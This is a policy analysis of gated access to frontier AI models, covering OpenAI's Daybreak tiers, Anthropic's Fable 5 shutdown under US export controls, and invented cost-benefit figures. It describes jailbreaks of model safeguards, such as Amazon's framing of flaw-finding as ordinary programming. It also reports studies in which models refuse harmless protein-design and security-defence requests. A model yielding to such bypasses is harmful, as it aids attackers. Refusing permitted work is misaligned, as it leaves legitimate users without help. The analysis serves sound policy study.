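Individuals applying for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid account and pass an identity check. They also need a hardware security key, a small physical device that proves the right person is signing in. OpenAI turns off password sign-in and codes sent by email or text message for these accounts, so a thief can't get in with a stolen password. Users who lose all their keys and recovery codes may lose the account for good. OpenAI gave people who already had access until 1 October 2026 to comply.

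An administrator must submit the organisation's application, describing its security work and saying which workspace it will use. OpenAI considers identity, risk and intended use, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A large contract doesn't guarantee approval. Once approved, the organisation chooses which employees or projects get access, and in OpenAI's Codex app the looser setting stays off until someone turns it on. This reduces the damage if a criminal gets into the account of an employee who never needed the access.

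Approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell the access, pass other people's requests through it or build it into a product for customers. A hardware key protects well against theft but only weakly against resale, since a dishonest customer could sign in with the key and forward strangers' requests. OpenAI has to catch this forwarding through monitoring.

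Daybreak doesn't switch off every safeguard, even at the Red level. In May, OpenAI said it would still block verified defenders from stealing credentials, hiding in a network, deploying malware or exploiting other people's systems. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results for a set of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95%. Blue makes much more difference for moderately risky work, raising Sol's completion rate from 5% to 90% on requests to write an exploit that proves a flaw is real.

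These figures are good evidence that the levels give access to different abilities. They do not measure how many dishonest applicants get through, which matters just as much. OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities among the threats it plans for, but it has not published an estimate of how common such identities are.

### How OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

Astra's Critical rating for hacking made it harder to decide how much of the model to restrict. OpenAI could have kept the whole model private, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview, but it blocked some functions instead.

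The release began on 3 September 2026 with a limited set of Daybreak organisations. Paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Even this short wait annoyed customers, and TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised.

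Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that, with the standard safeguards, Astra reviews code for security problems and writes patches but refuses to create exploits. In OpenAI's tests, it completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits with these safeguards and 92% with the Blue setting. Its completion rate for simulated attacks on a client's systems rose from 7.4% to 76.9% with Blue, but Astra still completed only 3.5% of the advanced requests.

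However, most Blue users can't get those results. On 1 September, OpenAI planned to extend the advanced functions to Blue users after the first testers. In late November, Astra's standard safeguards still applied to Blue users, except those inside an organisation with Red approval. For GPT-6.2 Astra, even those users need the Red setting. So an independent researcher who has passed every check available to individuals still can't use either Astra model to write an exploit.

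That researcher can still use GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals. They lose Astra's advantage over Sol, which is probably small for checking a known flaw and larger for finding new ones in hardened software. Fried reported that OpenAI admitted the restrictions would also stop some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses.

The design depends on the safeguards working, since the dangerous ability is present in the model that millions of people use. Four private companies tried to jailbreak Astra before its release, with more information about its defences than an ordinary user gets, and found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. But OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added defences against them. It expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model of this type, and hopes to make them slow and expensive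 to find.

On the evidence available in September, this was a better choice than keeping the model private. People who needed Astra for law, medicine or ordinary programming lost little. A serious jailbreak that couldn't be fixed quickly would change that judgement.

### A programme for biology

OpenAI runs a separate programme for biology. Astra's standard safeguards limit help that would make risky laboratory work easier, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus or improving a method for growing a toxin. Organisations can get some of this help through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

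The applicant has to prove their identity, their connection to the organisation and their authority to apply for it. The research must fit the organisation's mission, so a vaccine institute could ask for help with vaccines, but a marketing firm would have trouble getting access for virology. Approved uses include developing medicines, public-health work, analysing genetic data and supervised teaching. The organisation also needs channels for reporting misconduct, controls against dishonest insiders and a named person who oversees the access. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI can suspend access whenever it considers this necessary, without a refund.

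OpenAI has a stricter gate for GPT-Rosalind, its most capable life sciences model. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) describes the April launch to selected companies and other organisations. OpenAI's *Request access* states that organisations must limit access to staff with a defined need and that the application includes a government ID check.

Unlike Daybreak Blue, neither programme has a route for individuals. This makes some sense, because dangerous biology needs a laboratory, and an institution can check what its staff do there. But the restriction is harder on a computational biologist between jobs, or on a small laboratory with no compliance department. OpenAI concedes in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

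### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose a hosted model has 1,000,000 users. Of these, 100 would use it to attack someone, and the other 999,900 are legitimate. The risky function is writing exploits, which 20,000 of the legitimate users need for their work. The authority can choose among four gates.

| Gate | Attackers stopped | Legitimate users who lose something |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | 100 | 999,900 |
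| Ban foreigners | 70 | 599,930 |
| Block the function | 90 | 20,000 |
| Block the function, with verified exemptions | 88 | 2,000 |

The ban cuts off 600,000 foreigners, 70 of whom are attackers. Blocking the function stops 90 attackers, and the other 10 use jailbreaks to get around it. With exemptions, 18,000 of the 20,000 professionals pass the check and get the function back, but two attackers also pass with false papers.

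Blocking the function is better than the foreigner ban in every respect. It stops 20 more attackers and affects 579,930 fewer legitimate users. Adding exemptions also beats the ban on both counts. A court that applied the proportionality test to these numbers would find the ban suitable, since it stops 70 attackers, but not necessary.

None of the remaining three gates in the table is dominated, because among them, stopping more attackers always means cutting off more legitimate users. Moving from the function block with exemptions to withdrawal stops 12 more attackers and cuts off 997,900 more legitimate users, or about 83,000 for each extra attacker stopped.

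On average, withdrawal cuts off about 10,000 legitimate users for each attacker it stops. This is far lower than the figure for the additional attackers alone because it also counts 88 attackers whom the narrower gate would have stopped anyway. An authority that compares withdrawal only with doing nothing will wrongly credit withdrawal with stopping those 88.

Every loss also counts equally in these numbers, which makes withdrawal look better than it is. Withdrawal takes the whole model away from each person affected, while a function block removes only one ability.

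The result depends heavily on how well the function block works. If someone published a jailbreak that cut the number of attackers the block stopped from 90 to 50, the ban would no longer be dominated, since it would stop 20 more attackers than the block. But it would still deny access to about 29,000 legitimate users for each additional attacker stopped. A supporter of a nationality ban therefore needs evidence that the safeguards are failing and that the company can't repair them soon.

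### When withdrawal is worth it

Whether 83,000 users per attacker is too many depends on what the attacker would do. If each affected legitimate user loses $100 on average, moving from exemptions to withdrawal costs about $8.3 million for each extra attacker stopped.

But there is a cheaper step in between. The authority could cancel the exemptions and keep the rest of the model open. This would stop two more attackers and cost 18,000 professionals $100 each, or $900,000 per attacker. Going on from there to withdrawal would stop the last ten at about $9.8 million each. On these assumptions, the best gate depends on the expected harm from one attacker:

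| Expected harm per attacker | Best gate |
|---|---|
| Below $900,000 | Block the function, with exemptions |
| $900,000 to $9.8 million | Block the function for everyone |
| Above $9.8 million | Withdraw the model |

Most criminal hackers would fall in the first row. A few attacks do many millions of dollars of damage, but the figure is an average over everyone who tries, including the many who fail. Cancelling the exemptions would also cost more than $100 per person if the professionals were using that function to protect hospitals.

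The answer can be very different for biology. Suppose that each attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a pandemic that kills a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths per attacker. If the authority values preventing a death at $10 million, the expected harm per attacker is $1 billion, about a hundred times the threshold for withdrawal. Withdrawal would be justified even if nine of the ten extra attackers could get the same help from another model. If the chance is instead 1 in 10 million, the expected harm is $1 million, barely enough to justify cancelling the exemptions. These probabilities are so uncertain that two careful people can agree on every other number and still disagree about withdrawal.

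The attackers who get past a narrow gate may be the most dangerous ones, because it takes some skill to find a new jailbreak or forge a professional identity that survives checks. If the 12 who remain are much more capable than the 88 whom the gate stops, an authority that uses the average harm per attacker will underestimate the value of stopping the 12. But skilled attackers are also the most likely to have alternatives. If eight of the 12 would switch to an open-weight model, withdrawal would stop only four, and about 250,000 legitimate users would lose access for each attacker stopped.

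The way an authority words its aim can determine whether a narrower gate is enough, before anyone looks at the numbers. If the aim is to stop every attacker, only withdrawal achieves it, so withdrawal automatically passes the necessity step. If the aim is to greatly reduce attacks, a narrower gate that stops 88 of 100 achieves it "in a real and substantial manner", and withdrawal goes too far. The second wording makes more sense for ordinary cybercrime, since no government stops every burglar, but for a weapon that could kill millions, even one remaining attacker may be too many.

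A short withdrawal can be justified by much less than a long one. Suppose someone publishes a universal jailbreak for a model that can attack hardened systems, and the provider needs four days to build and test a repair. Attackers would rush to use the jailbreak before the repair, so closing the model would prevent an unusual amount of harm for each day that legitimate users lost. The provider could first try blocking the attack function for everyone. If the jailbreak defeats that block too, no narrower gate would work until the repair was ready, and closing the model for those four days would pass the necessity step.

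## What happened when the United States cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government barred foreigners from both, and by that night nobody, including Americans, could use either.

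Anthropic had expected people to attack Fable's safeguards. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it doubled the staff working on them in the month before launch. The company also set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that, according to a source close to the company, officials had known about the release date and had not objected.

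### From a phone call to a shutdown

The government and Anthropic already distrusted each other. In February, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk because it would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a later quarrel over who had access to Mythos. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic then told the officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to the company said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Even before Fable came out, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls.

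Then researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding during a call about something else with White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

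The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote the next day that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Sacks accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

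Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m., both models were offline.

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend. On Monday they met officials at the Commerce Department, including the National Cyber Director, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Herrera and Nolan write that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, but that the two sides were reportedly working on a deal by Thursday. Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on 26 June and lifted them on 30 June, after 18 days.

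### Deemed exports

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the government privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department sends such letters fairly regularly to chip companies about Chinese customers, but had never sent one this broad.

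Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal authorities the letter cited. One is the power to impose interim controls under section 1758 of the 2018 Act, which also requires officials to consider whether foreign countries already have a technology. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might be diverted to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick applied the requirement to foreigners everywhere.

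The order even applied to foreigners in the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as exporting it to that person's home country. Citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons. So a Canadian engineer in San Francisco with a green card could have used Fable, but a Canadian colleague on a temporary work visa would have needed a licence. The rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

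It is doubtful that using a hosted model counts as a "release" of technology. Someone who receives the weights clearly receives the technology, but a Fable customer only sends a question and gets an answer. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law didn't cover it.

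The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by distillation, so access amounts to release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, providing a chatbot's answers probably doesn't count as a release just because companies can use them for distillation.

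In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) offers a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that contains a working attack might itself be controlled. But Rozenshtein points out that this would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't block such answers. The legal question therefore depends partly on how serious the bypass was.

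### Why Americans lost access too

Lutnick's order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, so guessing who was American would have been risky.

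Business customers made the problem harder. A company might have built Fable into a sales or coding tool that sends requests in the background, in which case Anthropic would see the company's account but not the nationality of the employee using the tool. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that even indirect use by foreign staff could fall under the order.

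*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that shutting down the models may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic. The shutdown did make the order more visible. Still, the technical explanation is convincing, because Anthropic had a huge number of users and only a few hours to comply.

The exemption of 26 June avoided the problem by listing approved organisations and covering their foreign employees, so Anthropic had to identify only the organisation. If the first letter had included such a list, at least some American hospitals, banks and security teams could have kept their access.

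### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might get the models, but he gave no facts to support this. Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from Sacks and unnamed officials. Anthropic gave its own account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and its post of 30 June.

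| Point in dispute | Government and its officials | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the bypass? | It gave access to the abilities of a cyber weapon, according to Sacks | It was narrow and exposed no ability unique to Mythos |
| Could other models do the same? | Other models on the market fell below the level of Mythos | Several weaker public models could do everything in Amazon's report |
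| Had China gained access? | Officials reportedly suspected that a China-linked group had | Officials never raised this in talks about the bypass, and the company blocks use from China |
| Did the company cooperate? | Amodei refused to fix or withdraw Fable | Officials gave 90 minutes' notice and only verbal evidence |

The suspicion about China would be the best reason for an emergency order, but the evidence for it is very thin. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model*, traces the suspicion to unnamed sources who spoke to the news site Semafor. It was unclear how the government came to suspect this.

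Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws by presenting the work as ordinary programming. On 12 June, Anthropic described the results as a few minor flaws that were already known. In a later post, the company added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. That makes the finding somewhat more serious than Anthropic's first statement suggested, because Fable's safeguards should have blocked the request.

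Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far weaker than Fable. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers almost no new capability.

The only outside expert known to have read Amazon's report at the time was Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a member of a Commerce Department advisory committee. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* reports her conclusion that the researchers had obtained the kind of help defenders need every day. Anthropic chose her and gave her the report, but she said the company was not paying her, according to The Atlantic, as quoted in Willison (2026).

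About 100 security professionals also argued in an open letter that other models could do similar work. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that they included people from Nvidia, Google and Adobe. Their experience gives the letter some weight, but Moussouris wrote that her fellow signatories had not yet read Amazon's report. The signatories also went further than Anthropic by arguing that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic maintains that Mythos 5 does this more effectively than any other model.

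Anthropic says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This supports the company's view that Fable was hard to misuse, but it doesn't show whether weaker models could match what Amazon had found. The public evidence on that question is Anthropic's own tests and the judgement of one expert it selected. The claim that weaker models could do so is plausible and specific enough for others to check, but it comes from a party to the dispute.

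### How each model came back

Mythos 5 returned first, while Fable 5 remained restricted. From 26 June, Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations on Lutnick's list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The first to regain access were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

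His letter of 30 June ended the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). On 1 July, Fable became available again worldwide on Anthropic's own platforms. Customers using it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait a little longer.

When the controls ended, not everyone who had used Mythos 5 regained access. Anthropic said it was still "coordinating" with the government on access for other Glasswing partners at home and abroad. The government therefore kept some influence over which customers could use the model, even though the law no longer required a licence.

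Fable came back with a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the filter blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Moussouris had argued that nobody could fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic largely blocked it, but conceded that the filter would also stop harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

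Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to any new model that significantly advances abilities that matter for national security, along with its safeguards. The company said it would quickly report significant jailbreaks, give the government computing power for research and help write a voluntary standard for the industry.

Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft has four criteria: how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first two. But it might score higher on the last because it was simple. This may partly explain the dispute, since an official who hears that anyone could repeat the bypass will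 worry more than an engineer who knows it achieves little.

### Did the order fit the danger?

The order named two models but did not specify a dangerous capability. A foreign chemist who used Fable to summarise papers lost access, as did a foreign hacker. The cited regulation concerns military intelligence, but Lutnick did not explain which military uses the models made possible. An administration official told Axios that anything at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government before release. Developers can't test against this rough threshold unless officials publish how they measure it.

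The order also treated two different problems as one. Amazon had found a weakness in Fable's safeguards, and the remedy was a better filter. Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards, so a bypass of Fable's filters was no reason to take Mythos away from vetted defenders. If officials were worried about which companies had Mythos, they had reason to review its customer list. Even if they had both worries, they could have addressed each without closing the other model.

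On the public evidence, the demonstrated ability was not new. But the safeguards may have been blocking abilities that were new, since Mythos 5 was probably the strongest hacking model any company had released to customers. The marginal risk therefore depended on whether Amazon's technique could be extended to unlock many more of the model's abilities. Anthropic reported that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable, and Kahn writes that Amazon's technique did not unlock the model's most potent abilities, such as chaining flaws into a complete attack.

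As written, the ban would have done little to stop the attackers it was meant for. Anthropic already blocked users in China, so a Chinese intelligence officer who wanted Fable would have had to hide their location anyway, and could also have claimed to be American. Anthropic could not check passports, so it shut out everyone, which was much more effective. But the shutdown did not affect the other models that could reproduce Amazon's results, including the Chinese one.

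Officials could have taken narrower measures, such as limiting the order to the countries named in the regulation, exempting trusted organisations from the start, or suspending Fable and leaving Mythos 5 with its vetted users. They could also have asked Anthropic to switch off all cybersecurity help in Fable until it had a better filter. The administration says it did ask for something milder, and Amodei refused. But Anthropic could not have trained and tested a new filter in 90 minutes, so it could meet that deadline only by withdrawing the models. The order would probably have failed the necessity step of the proportionality test.

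Hundreds of millions of people lost access to Fable 5, and nearly all of them had nothing to do with hacking. The order also worried allied governments. The loss to users was smaller than it might appear from their number, because Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed online. Someone drafting a contract could switch to Opus with little trouble, but security teams that needed Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software, the users Glasswing was meant to help first, had no equally good substitute.

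### The case for acting anyway

Officials knew less on 12 June than is known now. A company had warned them about Anthropic's newest product even though it had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic. Other companies were calling too. Anthropic itself had described Mythos-class models as too dangerous to release without safeguards, and a credible tester had now got past some of those safeguards. Mayer Brown doubts parts of the legal basis for the cutoff but accepts that public evidence about the models' hacking abilities supported concern about foreign intelligence services.

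A mistaken restriction was also easier to reverse than a mistaken decision to leave access open, because the government could lift a restriction within days but could not undo an attack that a foreign service had built with Fable. An ordinary regulation would have taken months, while an "is informed" letter took hours. If Anthropic did refuse even a short pause, officials had few gentler options left that evening.

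This is a good argument for closing Fable for a few days but a much weaker one for closing it for 18, because officials did not need weeks of negotiation to check whether other models could repeat Amazon's results. By 15 June, Anthropic had publicly claimed that other models could, Moussouris had published her assessment, and CAISI had the expertise to test Anthropic's claim. Unless officials had better evidence about China than they have revealed, the uncertainty that justified an emergency order should have shrunk quickly.

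Supporters can also point to what the government obtained. Fable has a better filter, officials will see future safeguards before release, and the companies are working on a common scale for jailbreaks. Amazon's security chief, Amy Herzog, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the latest version further reduced the risk of misuse. These are real gains, but some of the promises extend existing practice, since Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years.

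The concessions don't show that the danger was real, because a company that is losing customers every day will promise a lot to get its product back either way. Nolan quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, who warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government. A developer has a reason not to report a small weakness if it expects a shutdown to follow.

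### What the government has not explained

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. S&P Global (2026) also reports that the order did not go through interagency review, which Kessler said the law did not require for such letters. If CAISI assessed the bypass before 12 June, its findings would show whether the government had good grounds for the order.

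Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already asked for that evidence. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) contains 12 questions, including whether other models had the same ability, whether officials had tested them against the same standard, and what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted. After the government first relaxed the controls, Axios reported that it was still unclear how the company had resolved officials' concerns.

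It is also unclear how much the earlier quarrels mattered. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic, and Kahn cites a report that officials were annoyed by the company's choice of Moussouris, whom they considered a "radical Democrat". Sacks denied any link to the earlier disputes. The limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview are some evidence that the government's worries went beyond one company. But the government only made a request to OpenAI, while it threatened Anthropic with prosecution.

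On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The lawsuit might have forced the government to explain itself, but Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that the company dropped it after access returned. The case therefore produced no ruling on whether letting a foreigner use a hosted model counts as an export.

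## How can low-risk users be protected?

A low-risk user is someone whose use of a model is very unlikely to cause serious harm, given what they ask for and the circumstances. A nurse who wants help reading a blood test is low-risk, and so is a programmer who looks for flaws in their own company's code. If the programmer uses the model to look for flaws in a stranger's server the next day, they are no longer low-risk, even though their nationality, job and address are the same.

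A provider can learn a lot from the content of a request. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging a security request by how much it would contribute to an attack, how harmful the attack would be, how much the answer would help a defender, how often legitimate users ask for such things, and how technically complex the task is. In one of its examples, three frontier models refused a request but complied with a version that differed only in its introduction. But a request to scan a private codebase for common flaws could come from the owner or from someone who has just stolen the code, so the provider also has to look at the circumstances, such as whether the user controls the code and whether the account's activity has suddenly changed.

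Nationality is a poor substitute for this information. In the invented population from the earlier comparison of gates, 1,000,000 people use a hosted model, and 70 of the 100 attackers are among its 600,000 foreign users. About one in 8,600 foreign users is an attacker, compared with one in 13,300 citizens. Foreign users are more likely to be attackers, but the probability for each is only about 0.01%.

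A user's employer isn't a much better guide. Criminals sometimes misuse models through stolen company logins, as Anthropic reports in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, and a volunteer who maintains important software may have no employer for that work. A user's country matters more when the feared attacker is a state, because a government can force a local company to hand over its access. Anthropic considers this risk when it decides who may use its models' more dangerous cyber functions. Considering a user's country is sensible when a company wants to write exploits, but it doesn't justify refusing to help a student in the same country with chemistry homework.

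### One million users and 100 attackers

Suppose 100 of a provider's 1,000,000 users are attackers, and the provider screens everyone. If the screen catches 95% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.5% of other users, it flags 95 attackers and about 5,000 harmless users. Fewer than 2% of the flagged users are attackers.

This happens because there are about 10,000 harmless users for every attacker, so even a small error rate flags many harmless people. For half of the flagged people to be attackers, the screen could wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,500 harmless users.

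Repeated screening adds errors. If the provider screened users every month and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 58,000 harmless users at least once in a year. In practice, it would repeatedly flag the same people, such as virologists and security researchers, because their ordinary work looks suspicious.

The provider could screen only people who ask for exploits, including the 20,000 harmless users who need them for work. At the same error rates, it would wrongly flag 100 of these users, and nearly half of those flagged would be attackers. But these professionals' requests closely resemble an attacker's, so the screen could wrongly flag more of them. If it wrongly flagged 10%, attackers would again make up less than 5% of the flagged group.

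A flag of this kind justifies a closer look but not a ban. Banning everyone the screen flagged would remove about 53 harmless users for each attacker, and the attackers are the most likely to have a second account ready.

Switching the flagged user to a weaker model does much less damage, because a harmless user still gets a somewhat worse answer and an attacker doesn't get the frontier ability. The provider can also ask the user a question, but an attacker can lie, as the hacker who broke into at least 14 companies did. A request the provider can check is better, such as asking the user to place a particular file on the server they claim to own.

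Human review is more accurate but slow. At ten minutes a case, 5,095 cases would take about 850 hours, or roughly five months of one person's work. Suppose the reviewers recognised 90% of the attackers and wrongly suspected 2% of the others. They would confirm the flags on about 86 attackers and 100 harmless people, so more than half of the confirmed flags would still be wrong.

If a provider has direct evidence of an attack, however, such as an account breaking into a hospital's network, it should suspend the account immediately and review the case afterwards.

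### How often models refuse harmless requests

A wrongful-flag rate of 0.5% is optimistic for some kinds of work. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differed mainly in the target. One task was to design a protein that binds tightly to EGFR (a human protein) in one version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in another, and a staphylococcal toxin in the third. They sent all 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each, and had other language models classify the answers.

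| Model | Refused, harmless human protein | Refused, toxin or tightly regulated pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |

Opus 4.7 refused harmless requests more than twice as often as Opus 4.6. This added no protection against the most dangerous requests, because Opus 4.6 already refused all of them. Grok 4.20 rarely refused the harmless requests, but it refused every time on a separate set of 15 openly harmful prompts. So a model can refuse obvious misuse without refusing most legitimate protein design.

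A refusal in the right-hand column isn't always correct, because a scientist might want to block a toxin to treat poisoning. The prompts also cover only protein design, so the rates are weak evidence of how models handle a student's biology questions. Weidener and colleagues work for a company whose researchers had encountered the same refusals in their own work. Newer models have replaced most of those they tested. In SecureBio's more recent tests, which used different prompts, GPT-6 Astra refused 4.7% of harmless biology requests.

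The best study on security, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), uses real requests but old models. Its 2,390 requests come from an American competition in which student teams defend live networks against professional attackers. The organisers had approved this work, so every refusal was a mistake. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague answers as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests for help hardening a system against attack, but none for help reading logs.

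The models refused 21.8% of the students' requests that mentioned authorisation, but only 11.6% of those that didn't. When Campbell and colleagues removed the claims of permission from the first group of requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Some caution about such claims is justified, because criminals make them too. Honest defenders therefore need a way to prove permission outside the conversation, such as a verified account.

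These rates don't carry over to the models of late 2026, but users still run into filters. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) estimated that Fable's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw them intervene on about 8% of its tasks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Neither the 5% nor the 8% figure separates wrongful interventions from correct ones, but with so few attackers among the users, nearly all the interrupted sessions must have been harmless.

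After Fable returned in July, users on Reddit and elsewhere complained that its filters blocked ordinary software development, according to it-daily's *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5*. Biology users had more reason to complain, because Anthropic had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges this and explains that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules and reduced these interruptions by about 85%. People could then get help from Fable with lab results and symptoms, but professional work in virology, toxicology and drug design still went to a weaker model.

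### A usable default level and a fallback

The most useful protection is a default level of access that lets people do most ordinary work without applying. Anyone can use Anthropic's public models to review code, model threats, patch known problems and look for flaws in their own software. An attacker can paste in somebody else's code and claim to own it, but this adds little risk as long as an open-weight model can find the same flaws.

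A more permissive default also makes minor jailbreaks riskier. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and a minor jailbreak may unlock only those requests. If the company narrows the margin, it refuses fewer harmless users, but the same jailbreak is more likely to unlock something dangerous.

When a filter blocks a request, a weaker model can answer instead so that the user can keep working. In conversations with Anthropic's Fable models, an Opus model answers blocked requests, and the user sees a notice and a label, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Developers who use the API have to set up this fallback themselves, and until they do, a blocked request returns no answer. An attacker also gets help from the weaker model and learns roughly where the filter's boundary is. That seems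 acceptable, because the attacker could get similar help elsewhere.

Anthropic charges for some blocked requests even when Fable has produced nothing, including those that its biology filter stops. This makes it more expensive to attack the filter with thousands of attempts, but it also means that a toxicologist with a harmless question pays when the filter blocks it. The company should at least refund people whose requests it later finds to be harmless.

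### Criteria, reasons and appeals

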